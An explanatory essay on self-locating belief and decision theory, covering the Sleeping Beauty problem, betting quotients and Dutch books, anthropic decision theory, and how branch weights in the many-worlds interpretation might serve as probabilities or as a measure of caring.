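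"Halfers" answer 1/2. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake however the coin landed, so waking seems to give her no information about it. "Thirders" answer 1/3. They argue that if she learned that it was Monday, heads and tails would be equally likely, and if she learned that the coin had landed tails, Monday and Tuesday would be equally likely. She must therefore give equal credence to the three possible awakenings, and only one of them follows heads.

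Repeating the experiment would not settle the matter, because the long-run frequency of heads depends on whether we count awakenings or repetitions, as Armstrong (2011) points out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. In 1,000 repetitions, about 500 awakenings would follow heads and 1,000 would follow tails, so the coin would have landed heads in about a third of the awakenings but half of the repetitions.

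### A bet at every awakening

Suppose that every time Beauty wakes, she can pay x dollars for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads. After heads, buying gains her 1 − x. After tails, she loses x each time she buys. Let k be the number of these tails payouts that she counts as hers both to decide and to value. Writing P(H) and P(T) for her credences in heads and tails, her expected gain is

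P(H) × (1 − x) − k × P(T) × x,

which is zero when

x = P(H) / (P(H) + k × P(T)).

This x is her betting quotient, and k is the weight her concern gives to what happens on tails, just as the woman's concern gives a weight of three to damage to her house.

| Credence in heads | Betting quotient if k = 1 | Betting quotient if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

A betting quotient of 1/3 does not by itself show whether Beauty is a thirder who counts only the bet in front of her or a halfer who counts both bets.

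The number k depends on how closely Beauty thinks her choices at the two awakenings are linked and on how much she cares about the other awakening. Let r be her probability of buying at the other awakening if she buys now, minus her probability of buying there if she does not buy now. Let v be the value to her of a dollar at the other awakening, compared with a dollar now. Then k = 1 + r × v, so k is 2 only if r and v are both 1. If a halfer is sure that she chooses alike both times but cares half as much about the other awakening, k is 1.5 and her quotient is 0.4. Her quotient is also 0.4 if she cares equally about both awakenings but r is 1/2.

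### Which decision theory goes with which credence

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, as Jeffrey's ranking does. Beauty is in the same state of mind at both awakenings, so buying a ticket now is strong evidence that she also buys one at the other awakening, and r is close to 1. Under causal decision theory, only an act's effects matter. Buying now does not cause her to buy at the other awakening, so r is 0. If Beauty cares equally about her winnings on both days, k is 2 under evidential theory and 1 under causal theory.

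Christopher Hitchcock argued for the thirder's answer in 2004 with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Conitzer (2015) explains the bets in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a ticket that pays 30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, she pays 10 for a ticket that pays 20 if it landed heads. After heads, she loses 15 on the Sunday ticket and gains 10 on the waking ticket. After tails, she gains 15 on the Sunday ticket and loses 10 on each of two waking tickets. She loses 5 either way, although a halfer with k = 1 regards each bet as fair.

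Kai Draper and Joel Pust replied in 2008 that the argument fails against a halfer who follows evidential theory. They relied on Frank Arntzenius's 2002 point that such a Beauty calculates her expected utility differently. Accepting the waking bet would be evidence that she accepts it at every awakening. She would then gain 10 after heads but lose 20 after tails, an expected loss of 5, so she refuses.

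A thirder who follows evidential decision theory has a betting quotient of 1/5 on heads, so she will pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on tails. If she buys a dollar ticket on heads for 50 cents on Sunday, and one on tails for 80 cents each time she wakes, she loses 30 cents after heads and 10 cents after tails. Only the causal thirder and the evidential halfer, who both have a quotient of 1/3, are safe from such guaranteed losses. Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that no Dutch book works against either. Conitzer explains that the thirder multiplies probabilities by the number of awakenings and the evidential agent multiplies payoffs by it, which has the same effect on expected utility.

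Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty always has the same information when she wakes. Conitzer drops this assumption. In his variant, Beauty wakes on both days. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three of the four combinations of tosses are still possible, and each contains exactly one white awakening, so both halfers and thirders should give each a credence of 1/3. In two of the three, the second toss gave Tuesday's room the opposite colour.

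A bookmaker offers a ticket only in white and black rooms. It costs 24 and pays 33 if the Tuesday coin landed "opposite". A causal Beauty values the ticket at 2/3 × 33 = 22 and refuses it. An evidential Beauty reasons that if she buys it in a white room, she would also buy it in a black one. She would then gain 9 twice, or 18 in total, if the coin landed "opposite", and lose 24 once if it landed "grey". Her expected gain is 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she buys. If she has also paid 20 before the experiment for a ticket that pays 42 on "grey", she loses 2 however the coin landed.

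Conitzer considers this a serious problem for evidential decision theory. The example also helps an observer work out why someone has a quotient of 1/3 in the original problem. In a white room, the causal thirder's quotient on "opposite" is 2/3 and the evidential halfer's is 4/5, so their bets now differ. The test works only if the evidential halfer treats her choice in a white room as evidence about what she would do in a black one. Conitzer thinks it would be unreasonable not to. He argues that if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we should also expect her to be kind to people on her right.

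He gives a version without memory loss, in which two psychological twins wake in separate rooms and bet from a joint account that both want to maximize. They fall for the same bets. The joint account makes each twin value the other's winnings as much as her own. If each cared only about her own money, buying would be worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 to her, and she would refuse even if certain that her twin would choose as she did.

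### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong concludes that the right bet depends on how copies value each other, and that we can work it out without asking what Beauty's self-locating credences are. His *anthropic decision theory* uses the ordinary chance of each toss, the agent's utility function, and the knowledge that identical copies choose alike. In his version, at each awakening Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Paying at most £2/3 for this coupon is equivalent to a betting quotient of 1/3 on heads.

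Suppose first that Beauty wants to maximize the total winnings of all her awakenings. On Sunday she can see that if her policy is to pay x, the expected total is

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

so she would want to buy at any price below 2/3. If she can commit herself on Sunday, she will follow this policy when she wakes. Suppose instead that she treats the awakenings as separate people and cares about their average winnings. The expected average is ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x, and her top price is 1/2.

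Selfishness is harder to define. Armstrong uses a version in which the coin determines whether an incubator creates one person or two, and he calls the possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. After tails both exist, and after heads only one does, with each equally likely. If Sleeping Beauty identifies herself by her body, she is indifferent to gains and losses in a world containing only Snow White. Her expected gain at price x is then ½ × (1 − x) − ¼ × x, which is zero at x = 2/3, the most she will pay. If she identifies herself by her psychology, she counts whoever exists after heads as herself, and the most she will pay is 1/2.

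| What Beauty cares about | Top price for £1 on tails | Betting quotient on heads |
|---|---|---|
| A cause that every copy serves | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Total welfare of her copies | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Average welfare of her copies | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Herself, identified by body | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Herself, identified by psychology | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For the Beauty who identifies herself by her body, a change of belief could take the place of concern. The world where only Snow White exists has a chance of 1/4, and Sleeping Beauty gives it no weight because nothing there matters to her. She could instead rule it out on the evidence that she exists. Heads would then have a probability of ¼ / (¼ + ½) = 1/3, which is the thirder's credence. Her bets are the same whether that world has no probability or no importance, as with the man who did not care what happened after his death.

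If Beauty averages over other people as well as her copies, her quotient depends on how many other people there are. With N others, it is (2 + N) / (4 + 3N), which is 1/2 if there is nobody else, 3/7 if there is one other person, and about 0.35 if there are ten. It approaches 1/3 as N grows. It would be absurd for a credence about a coin to change in this way. Armstrong compares these changes to a known difficulty for halfers who treat themselves as random members of a "reference class" of observers, because their probabilities change with the size of the class.

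For the selfish cases, Armstrong needs the further principle that agents should make the same decisions in two problems if both give each agent the same possible combinations of choices, with the same utilities. A causal decision theorist could object that this treats separate people's choices as if they were one choice. Armstrong replies that even causal agents would want others, including their own future copies, to follow the principle. For agents who are not identical, he relies on beliefs that come true if everyone holds them. Two copies, for instance, will choose alike whatever they believe, so only the belief that they will choose alike comes true.

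### Credence without bets

Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool for these problems. If he is right, halfers and thirders have been arguing about what Beauty cares about, and there is no further fact about what she should believe.

Armstrong's calculations start from a probability of 1/2 for heads, but he does not regard this as the correct credence on waking. We could describe the same agents with the thirder's credences and different concern weights. The Beauty who cares about the total would then have k = 1, and the one who cares about the average would have k = 1/2, since (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 1/2. Armstrong accepts that his theory is compatible with various probability assignments and concludes that none of them is fundamental.

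Others reply that a credence should depend on evidence, regardless of how the agent would bet. Hitchcock's argument for 1/3 assumes that Beauty's credences should match her fair betting odds. Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, reject this assumption. They hold that someone who gives an event a probability of 1/2 should accept even odds on it only under certain conditions. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* denies that odds and credences differ here, but also denies that Hitchcock's bets show that a halfer is irrational. *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* considers which of the two should guide action if they do differ, and finds problems with both answers.

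Some arguments for the thirder's credence do not mention payoffs. *Sleeping Beauty* (Ackermans, 2024) uses an analogy in which Beauty has a lucid dream on each day. While dreaming, she can assign credence 1/4 to each combination of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday. Waking rules out heads and Tuesday, because the researchers let her sleep through Tuesday if the coin lands heads. Three equally likely possibilities remain, and the coin lands heads in one of them. *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) gives a similar argument that Beauty's credence in heads should fall below 1/2 on waking, using only principles that one group of halfers accepts. Two further assumptions about her dreams bring it down to 1/3. Milano's *Bayesian Beauty* also defends the thirder, by representing the problem within the standard Bayesian framework.

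A halfer could answer that a Beauty who does not dream was never in the state of uncertainty from which the dreamer updates. But halfers also have difficulties with evidence. Conitzer discusses a variant by Michael Titelbaum in which another coin decides whether Beauty sees red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. If she wakes and sees red, she can rule out only the combination of heads with blue on Monday. Three equally likely combinations remain, one of which has heads, so on the usual version of the halfer's rule her credence in heads drops to 1/3. Seeing blue would have the same effect. Briggs counted this against halfers, since the colour of the paper seems irrelevant to whether the original coin landed heads.

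Another version of the rule avoids this result. If Beauty treats her awakening as a random pick from those that actually occur, seeing red is certain in the remaining heads case and has a chance of 1/2 in each of the two tails cases. Bayes' rule then gives heads a probability of ¼ / (¼ + ⅛ + ⅛) = 1/2. So the credence the evidence supports depends on how she thinks of her awakening as a sample.

Measuring accuracy does not settle the question either. Suppose Beauty reports a credence r in heads each time she wakes, and we measure its inaccuracy by the squared distance from the truth. If we add up her errors over all awakenings, the expected inaccuracy is ½ × (1 − r)² + ½ × 2r², which is lowest at r = 1/3. If we average the errors within each run of the experiment, it is ½ × (1 − r)² + ½ × r², which is lowest at r = 1/2. A realist who says that belief aims at truth still has to decide whether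 being wrong twice after tails is twice as bad as being wrong once. This is the same choice between k = 2 and k = 1, applied to errors instead of dollars.

Offering a bet only once does not remove k. Suppose the researchers announce on Monday that it is Monday, and then sell a single ticket on heads. Thirders now have a credence of 1/2 in heads, as do "double halfers", who keep the same credence before and after the announcement. "Lewisian" halfers, named after David Lewis, start with 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for each tails awakening, so the announcement raises their credence in heads to 2/3. But a quotient of 2/3 does not identify a Lewisian halfer, because a Beauty who cares about average winnings has the same quotient. If the coin landed tails, she spreads Monday's loss over two awakenings, so her expected gain is ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x/2, which is zero when x = 2/3.

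How far Armstrong's theory dissolves the dispute depends on what the dispute was about. He applies the theory to a puzzle by Nick Bostrom, in which the universe contains either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and physics favours neither. A "presumptuous philosopher" who reasons as thirders do is nearly certain, before any experiment, that the universe is the larger one. Armstrong supposes that the small universe contains one such philosopher and the large one a trillion trillion. A selfish philosopher should then bet at even odds, while one who cares about the philosophers' total winnings should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one that the universe is the larger one. The extreme bet makes sense because so many philosophers would collect if it won.

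A physicist who asks which universe to expect still has no answer. A constructivist will say that nothing is missing once the bets are settled. A realist will say that the two philosophers could disagree about how much to care but agree about how surprised they would be to find themselves in the small universe. Armstrong's theory gives no guidance on how surprised they should be. It does show that the presumptuous philosopher's bets are poor evidence of overconfidence, since someone with a modest opinion and a great deal of concern for other people would make the same bets.

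### Forgotten chocolate

When Beauty bets for money, she keeps her winnings from both awakenings. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) replaces the money with an experience she will forget, eating a piece of chocolate. Each time she wakes, she chooses between getting the chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting it if a new random number between 0 and 1 is below p. If we define probability by such choices, her probability of heads is the value of p at which she is indifferent.

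Betting on heads gives her one piece of chocolate with probability 1/2. Suppose that eating chocolate twice is twice as good as eating it once, even if she forgets both times. The random number gives her an average of p pieces after heads and 2p after tails, so she is indifferent when

½ × p + ½ × 2p = ½,

which gives p = 1/3.

Now suppose that going through the same experience a second time adds nothing, so all that matters is whether she has it at least once. After tails, the chance that at least one of the two random numbers is below p is 1 − (1 − p)². She is indifferent when

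½ × p + ½ × (1 − (1 − p)²) = ½,

or p² − 3p + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is (3 − √5)/2, about 0.382. If a repeated chocolate is worth half as much as the first, p is 3 − √7, or about 0.354. Matolcsi concludes that p can be anywhere between 0.333 and 0.382, depending on one's philosophical views about repeated experiences.

The figure of 0.382 also depends on drawing a separate number at each awakening. If one number were used for both, the alternative lottery would give a Beauty who only cared about having the experience at least once that experience with probability p whichever way the coin landed, and she would be indifferent at p = 1/2. The coin and her evidence about it would be unchanged, so it is hard to regard 0.382 as her degree of belief in heads.

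In the forum discussion *simple dutch books versus sleeping beauty halfers*, one commenter takes another view of repeated experiences. The commenter assumes that a person has a total quantity of "realityfluid" that never increases, and that extra awakenings divide it, much as quantum theory divides a branch's weight when the branch splits. Half of it goes to the heads awakening and a quarter to each tails awakening. For a prize that Beauty consumes on the spot, her betting quotient on heads is 1/2, because the two tails awakenings together count as much as the one heads awakening. For money that she keeps until after the experiment, it would be 1/3, because if the coin lands tails, Beauty after the experiment has half of the realityfluid and has lost her stake twice.

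### Describing who gets what

Savage answered the examples of the picnic and Mr. Smith by including in a consequence everything the agent cares about. In Beauty's case, this means describing who receives each prize, and when. If the coin lands tails, the consequence of buying a heads ticket is a loss of x for the Monday awakening and a loss of x for the Tuesday awakening. A single utility function can then rank such lists by their total, their average, or whether anyone on them has a certain experience. The multiplier k becomes part of the list's value, so tails no longer needs a special weight.

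This works better here than it did for Mr. Smith because the comparisons it requires are possible. Researchers can wake someone twice after heads, whereas a wife cannot survive a fatal operation. Suppose they tell Beauty on Sunday that they will wake her twice whatever happens. She can choose to have chocolate at one awakening for certain, or enter a lottery with a known chance of chocolate at both awakenings and otherwise none. If she is indifferent when the chance is 1/2, she values chocolate at both awakenings twice as much as chocolate at one, even though she forgets the first awakening. If she accepts the lottery only when the chance is 1, the second chocolate adds nothing for her. Her answer does not depend on her opinion about the coin in the original experiment.

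This depends on Beauty caring about the awakenings in the same way on Sunday as she will when she wakes. If she wakes up caring only about "me, now", her preferences differ from those she had when she made the plan. Armstrong compares copies with this kind of concern to two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. They would describe their preferences in the same words but disagree about which outcomes are better. We can put such concern into a utility function over outcomes if we replace "me" with a name or a date, such as "the Monday awakening". But Beauty does not know what day it is, so she cannot make this replacement without first dividing her credence between the days, which means that acting on indexical concern still requires self-locating credence.

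Describing the recipients is essential when an act changes how many there are. Suppose a machine will duplicate its user if a fair coin lands tails. Someone who refuses to use it will have a welfare of 12. If she uses it, each resulting person will have a welfare of 10. She should refuse if she cares about average welfare, since using the machine lowers the expected average from 12 to 10. But if she cares about total welfare, she should use it, because the expected total rises from 12 to ½ × 10 + ½ × 20 = 15.

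A fixed concern weight on tails cannot represent the second preference. Giving tails a weight of 2 makes refusing worth ½ × 12 + ½ × 2 × 12 = 18 and using the machine worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 × 10 = 15, which is the wrong order. Raising the probability of tails to 2/3 fails too, since refusing would still be worth 12 and using the machine 10. We could make tails more probable, or more important, only for using the machine, but then probability or utility would depend on the act. Baccelli showed how little we can learn from choices if both may depend on the act. If we describe the consequence as "two people with a welfare of 10 each", the coin keeps its probability of 1/2 and the same utility function applies to both acts.

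These choices also depend on where the agent puts the zero of the welfare scale, which bets cannot reveal. If we subtract 20 from every welfare number in the example, refusing has an expected total of −8 and using the machine has one of ½ × (−10) + ½ × (−20) = −15, so someone who cares about the total should now refuse. The subtraction would not change Beauty's bets, because her choice of bet does not affect how many times she wakes. When an act creates copies, zero has to be the level at which an extra copy's life makes the total neither better nor worse, and only choices about whether such a copy should exist can show where an agent puts that level.

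## Concern for future selves in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics

Sleeping Beauty and the duplicating machine are thought experiments, but if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, people divide into several successors all the time. The interpretation, which Hugh Everett III published in 1957, implies that every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe with its own continuation of the person who made the measurement. Each branch has a number that obeys the rules of probability, although every branch is certain to exist. Some defenders of the interpretation take this number to measure how much a rational agent cares about the branch.

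### Branches and their weights

In quantum theory, an atom can be in a *superposition*, a state that combines several alternatives, each with a number called its amplitude. The atom's spin, for example, might combine "up" with amplitude √0.3 and "down" with amplitude √0.7. In the textbook version of the theory, a measurement leaves only one alternative. Under the *Born rule*, the chance of each result is its amplitude squared, here 0.3 for "up" and 0.7 for "down".

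Everett dropped the assumption that a measurement eliminates alternatives. If the ordinary quantum equations also apply to the measuring device and the experimenter, then after the measurement one copy of the experimenter reads "up" and another reads "down". Interactions with the surroundings, a process called *decoherence*, keep the two copies from affecting each other, so each is in effect in a separate world, or branch. *Branch weight* is the squared amplitude that quantum theory gives to a branch. The "up" branch has a weight of 0.3 and the "down" branch 0.7. If a branch divides again, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the original.

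*Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (Greaves 2003) asks what Alice should expect if she knows all this and is about to make the measurement. Simon Saunders had argued in 1998 that she should be uncertain. On his argument, she cannot expect nothing, since surviving twice is not death, and she cannot expect to see both results at once, since nobody will have that experience. She must therefore expect to see one or the other, without knowing which. Greaves replies that people can be uncertain only if they think there is a fact they do not know. Alice already knows that she will have a successor who sees "up" and a successor who sees "down", and asking which one she will become wrongly assumes that she will become only one of them. Greaves later stopped opposing the description of Alice as uncertain, in *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, but held that the interpretation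 does not depend on describing her that way.

Without uncertainty, it is unclear why the numbers 0.3 and 0.7 should matter to Alice. Greaves distinguishes two problems here. The practical problem is how to choose when every result will happen, and the epistemic problem is how experiments could support a theory that predicts every result.

### The Deutsch-Wallace argument

The physicist David Deutsch proposed a solution to the practical problem in 1999, and the philosopher David Wallace developed it. They argue that a rational agent who knows the branch weights must choose between bets as if the weights were probabilities. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, points out that this would be more than ordinary decision theory can prove, since an agent can satisfy Savage's axioms and still assign probability 99/100 to heads on an apparently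 fair coin. Most theorists postulate that people should match their credences to known chances.

The first step concerns branches of equal weight. Wallace (2005) gives a simple version in *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper that he warns he may no longer endorse. A particle decays in one branch and not in the other. Bet A pays $1,000 if the particle decays, and bet B pays $1,000 if it does not. Suppose that, within a millisecond of the payment, a device erases every trace of the decay and of which bet the agent took. Both bets then lead to the same future, with one successor who has the money and one who does not, each with weight 1/2. An agent who does not care about that millisecond should be indifferent between the bets. She does not care about the erasure either, so she should still be indifferent if nothing is erased. Her concern for the two branches must therefore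 be equal.

Symmetry arguments of this kind usually fail in a single world, for a reason Wallace gives in a passage quoted in Price's *Probability in the Everett World*. If only one of two events will happen, anyone who knew which one it was would bet on it, however symmetrical the two looked beforehand. In a branching universe both happen, so there is no fact about which one will happen that could break the symmetry.

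The second step extends the result to unequal weights. Suppose "down" has a weight of 2/3 and "up" a weight of 1/3, and a bet pays on "down". The experimenter can link the atom to a second system in such a way that the "down" branch divides into two branches of weight 1/3. There are now three branches of equal weight, and the bet pays in two of them. By the first step, each branch counts equally, so the bet is worth

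2/3 × u(win) + 1/3 × u(lose).

Finer divisions cover every other fraction, and a further argument covers irrational weights.

This gives the value of the bet only when the experimenter uses the second system. To apply the result to a direct measurement, Deutsch and Wallace need an assumption that Wallace named *Measurement Neutrality*. Under this assumption, a rational agent is indifferent between two bets that measure the same quantity on the same state with the same payoffs, however the experimenter carries out the measurement.

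Wallace's 2009 proof starts from other axioms. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008), in a passage added after that proof appeared, counts four axioms about which acts are available, two general principles of rationality and four rationality axioms specific to branching. It objects that Wallace has shown only that these assumptions imply the Born rule, not that anyone should accept them. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) checks the formal steps, finds some problems and suggests corrections. Its sequel, *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018), is more critical, arguing that Wallace's central concepts are ambiguous and that he seems to rely on incompatible interpretations of these concepts to justify different axioms.

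### Weights as a measure of caring

Greaves accepts the conclusion of the argument but interprets it without uncertainty. In her example, someone who hates olives can sign a form before a spin measurement. If she signs, her "up" successor must eat olives and her "down" successor gets chocolate. If she does not sign, neither gets anything. Let chocolate have a utility of 1, nothing 0 and olives −1. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, signing is worth

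0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.4,

so she should sign. She knows that one successor will eat the olives, but she cares more about the other. The *caring measure* is branch weight read as how much a rational agent cares about that branch, instead of as its chance of happening.

Greaves relies on Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is having later selves with the right mental and causal connections to one's present self. These connections are why people who expect a single future care about it, so people who will have several successors with the same connections have the same reason to care about each. Parfit's view does not settle how to weigh one successor's interests against another's, and Greaves treats the Deutsch-Wallace theorem as an attempt to settle this.

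Greaves admits that her interpretation makes Measurement Neutrality less plausible. An agent who is only unsure which result she will see might not care how the device works. But an agent who cares about all her successors might care how many there are. Greaves calls the view that every successor counts equally *Egalitarianism*. In the example with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, an egalitarian values the bet differently for the two measurements.

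| | Direct measurement | Measurement with the second system |
|---|---|---|
| Branches in which the bet pays | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Total weight of those branches | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Egalitarian's concern for them | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Concern under the caring measure | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The egalitarian accepts the argument for equal weights and the calculation for three branches, and objects only to applying that calculation to the direct measurement. Greaves concludes that invoking Measurement Neutrality against the egalitarian would beg the question. She believes Measurement Neutrality is true, because it follows from the Born rule, but she does not think it can be a premise in a proof of that rule.

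Yet Greaves's interpretation may strengthen the first step. Price imagines an agent, Heretic, who knows that "up" and "down" each have a weight of 1/2 but decides as if the weights were 1/3 and 2/3. Heretic prefers to bet on "down" even if a device will erase the result, because she thinks she is twice as likely to win. Price takes this to show that the argument for equal weights already assumes the Born rule. But Heretic's reason depends on her being uncertain whether she will win. If she accepted Greaves's view, she would know that both bets lead to the same two successors, one rich and one poor. She could still prefer one bet, but only if she cared how the rich successor came to exist, even though no trace of that history would remain.

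Greaves's fallback is to accept the caring measure as a basic principle of rationality. She compares it to the principle that people should care about their own future selves. We can describe the causal and mental relations that connect a person to those selves, but a person could fail to care about their future selves without contradiction. David Papineau made a similar point about chance in 1996. People want good results, but an act that makes a good result probable may still fail to produce it. According to Papineau, there is no agreed justification for choosing such acts, so it is unfair to demand one only from believers in many worlds.

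### Rival measures

Greaves supports this fallback by arguing that no other systematic rule is plausible, and she rejects Egalitarianism because the number of branches is not well defined. Decoherence picks out branches only approximately, and a slightly different way of dividing the quantum state can greatly change their number. How finely we distinguish branches is also arbitrary. Branching is often continuous too, because many of the interactions that cause it depend on position. A "down" result with a weight of 0.7 might consist of a thousand branches under one description and a million under another, but their total weight is 0.7 under both.

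Wallace also objects on practical grounds. An agent who wanted as many successors as possible would have to track every radioactive decay that might cause branching, including those that never affect her. He compares this to wanting to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body. Nobody could act on such a desire, so it is doubtful that anybody really has it.

Saunders has more recently defended a way of counting that avoids the problem of number. If we divide every result into parts of equal weight, "down" will have seven parts for every three of "up", however small the parts are, so counting agrees with the Born rule. An egalitarian may ask why parts of equal weight should be the ones that count equally, and the erasure argument is one possible answer.

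David Albert suggested another rival rule as a counterexample. People might care about their successors in proportion to how fat they are as well as to branch weight, since there is more of a person in the branches where they are fatter. If two branches of equal weight contain successors of 60 and 90 kilograms, the rule gives them 40 and 60 per cent of the agent's concern. The rule is odd, but it is systematic and does not depend on the number of branches. The erasure argument does not refute it either, because an agent who followed it would not be indifferent to erasing the difference between the successors.

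### Where the weight belongs

Whether branch weight belongs to probability or utility depends on what we count as a state. If Alice knows the theory and her own situation, only one state is possible, and each of her acts leads to one certain consequence, a whole branching future. Writing w(i) for the weight of branch i and u(i) for the utility of what happens there, the utility of that future is

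U = Σ w(i) × u(i).

The state has probability one, so the weights are part of the utility function. They are like the rules for adding up or averaging what Beauty receives in her awakenings.

If Alice is unsure which physical theory is true, she has real uncertainty as well. Let p(T) be her credence in theory T, and w_T(i) the weight that branch i has if T is true. For a single-world theory, w_T(i) is the chance of result i. The value of an act is then

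Σ p(T) × [Σ w_T(i) × u(i)],

where the outer sum is over theories and the inner one is over results. Her credence multiplies across theories, and the branch weight multiplies within each.

Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 in many worlds, with a weight of 0.7 for "down", and a credence of 0.4 in a single-world theory that gives "down" a chance of 0.5. Signing the form is worth 0.4 if the first theory is true and 0 if the second is, so its overall value is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.24. She would bet on "down" as if its probability were 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62. Greaves calls the function that combines credence and concern in this way a *quasi-credence*. Only part of it is a degree of belief, because 0.42 of the 0.62 is her credence in many worlds multiplied by her weight of concern for "down".

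Greaves considers two ways to apply Savage's theory to such an agent. The first takes the states to be the possibilities Alice is uncertain about, namely which universe and which existing branch she is in. The second takes them to be complete histories, each of which follows a single path through the branching tree. The two methods coincide in a universe without branching. With branching, only the second applies Savage's axioms separately to what happens in each branch, and so yields a weighted sum. The first allows a weighted sum but does not require one, because its consequences can be whole branching futures and Savage's axioms permit any utility function over consequences. Greaves says that the Everett interpretation is "sunk" if only the first method is defensible. She argues that the second is a natural extension of Deutsch and Wallace's approach, but acknowledges that this is not a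 conclusive defence.

Both formulas also assume that the weights add up to one under every theory, so Alice does not care more about a universe because it has more successors in it. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 in each theory and can choose either 1 unit in every branch if many worlds is true or 1.5 units if it is false. With these weights, the options are worth 0.5 and 0.75, so she takes the second. If she counted each of two successors in full, the first would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and she would take it. Wallace excludes this way of counting with a principle he calls *branch indifference*, under which an agent does not care whether branching occurs, provided that no successor gains or loses anything afterwards. He concedes that it does not seem unreasonable to want many successors, and relies on the practical objections to counting them.

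### Concern that does not add up

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, argues that rationality does not require an agent's concern to be a weighted sum over branches. If many worlds is true, the branching universe is real, and an agent may have preferences about it as a whole. In a single world, the unrealized results are only possibilities, so there is no such whole to care about.

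The following choice shows what is at stake. In option A, a quantum measurement has two results of equal weight, and everything the agent values is lost in one of the two branches. In option B, everything depends on whether some distant digit of π is odd. If it is odd, she loses everything in every branch, and if it is even, she loses nothing. She has no idea whether it is odd, so her credence is 1/2. (A tossed coin might not do, because quantum events could affect how it lands, and it would then land both ways.)

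Suppose keeping everything has a utility of 1 and losing everything has a utility of 0. If an agent's concern is a weighted sum, A is certain to be worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2 to her, while B is worth 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise 0. Both have an expected utility of 1/2, so she is indifferent between them.

Someone who mainly wants something to survive somewhere may prefer A. If she values a future in which a share x of the weight survives at √x, A is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, to her, while B is still worth 0.5. Someone who hates it when some successors prosper and others are ruined may prefer B. If he values such a future at x², A is worth only 0.25 to him.

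All three agents can satisfy Savage's axioms if the only states are the possible facts about the digit. If each branch is treated as a further state, the second and third agents violate the sure-thing principle. Both options save everything in the first branch if the digit is even, and lose everything in the second branch if it is odd. If these two shared results are reversed, option A saves both branches if the digit is odd and neither if it is even, while B saves one branch in either case. The second and third agents then each switch their preference between A and B, although only the results shared by both options have changed.

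The choice also affects whether an observer could separate an agent's beliefs from her concern. If she is indifferent, a credence of 1/2 and a branch weight of 1/2 have the same effect on her bets, so an observer could not use them to tell the two apart. An agent with either of the other preferences treats the two differently, and an observer could detect this from her choices.

Price does not find such preferences strange. He imagines losing a leg to a shark and accepting surgery to replace it. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward with no legs. Price would be much less happy about this than about an ordinary risk of losing both legs, and it would not comfort him to learn that the other ward was in a branch with very low weight.

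He compares the choice to problems of distributive justice. A parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will leaves no child worse off, but many people would think it worse because it is unfair. An agent with many successors might likewise refuse to let any of them fall below some minimum for the sake of modest gains to others. She might also buy lottery tickets, accepting small losses for most successors so that one would certainly win the jackpot.

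#### Replies to Price

Price reports that Greaves replied, at a conference in 2007, that problems of distributive justice involve gains and losses to different people, whereas all of Alice's successors are Alice. On this view, her situation is more like an ordinary gamble, in which people readily accept a risk to themselves for the sake of a gain. Price objects that decision theory has no special role for the agent's own future. It also applies to someone on their deathbed arranging their children's welfare, and the only self that matters is the one making the choice.

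Wallace answers a similar challenge by Adam Elga, who suggested that someone might want variety among their successors. They would rather be a physicist than a musician, but would prefer a future with some of each to one in which every successor is a physicist. Wallace first replies that people already have preferences like this without branching. Someone with one square of chocolate may prefer to give it to Alice rather than Bob, but would rather toss a coin than do either. We can account for this by including the fairness of the procedure in the consequence. Wallace's second reply covers the case where we rule out including the procedure by supposing that the agent forgets having made the decision. A successor who was about to become a musician would then change his mind and become a physicist.

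The first reply, Savage's remedy for the picnic, brings back impossible acts, such as one whose consequence in one branch is "I have two legs and my twin in the other branch has none" even though the twin in the other branch is healthy. The second reply works only if each successor stops caring about the other branches. Price considers survivors who still care about the whole group's welfare, and such a successor could stick to the original plan.

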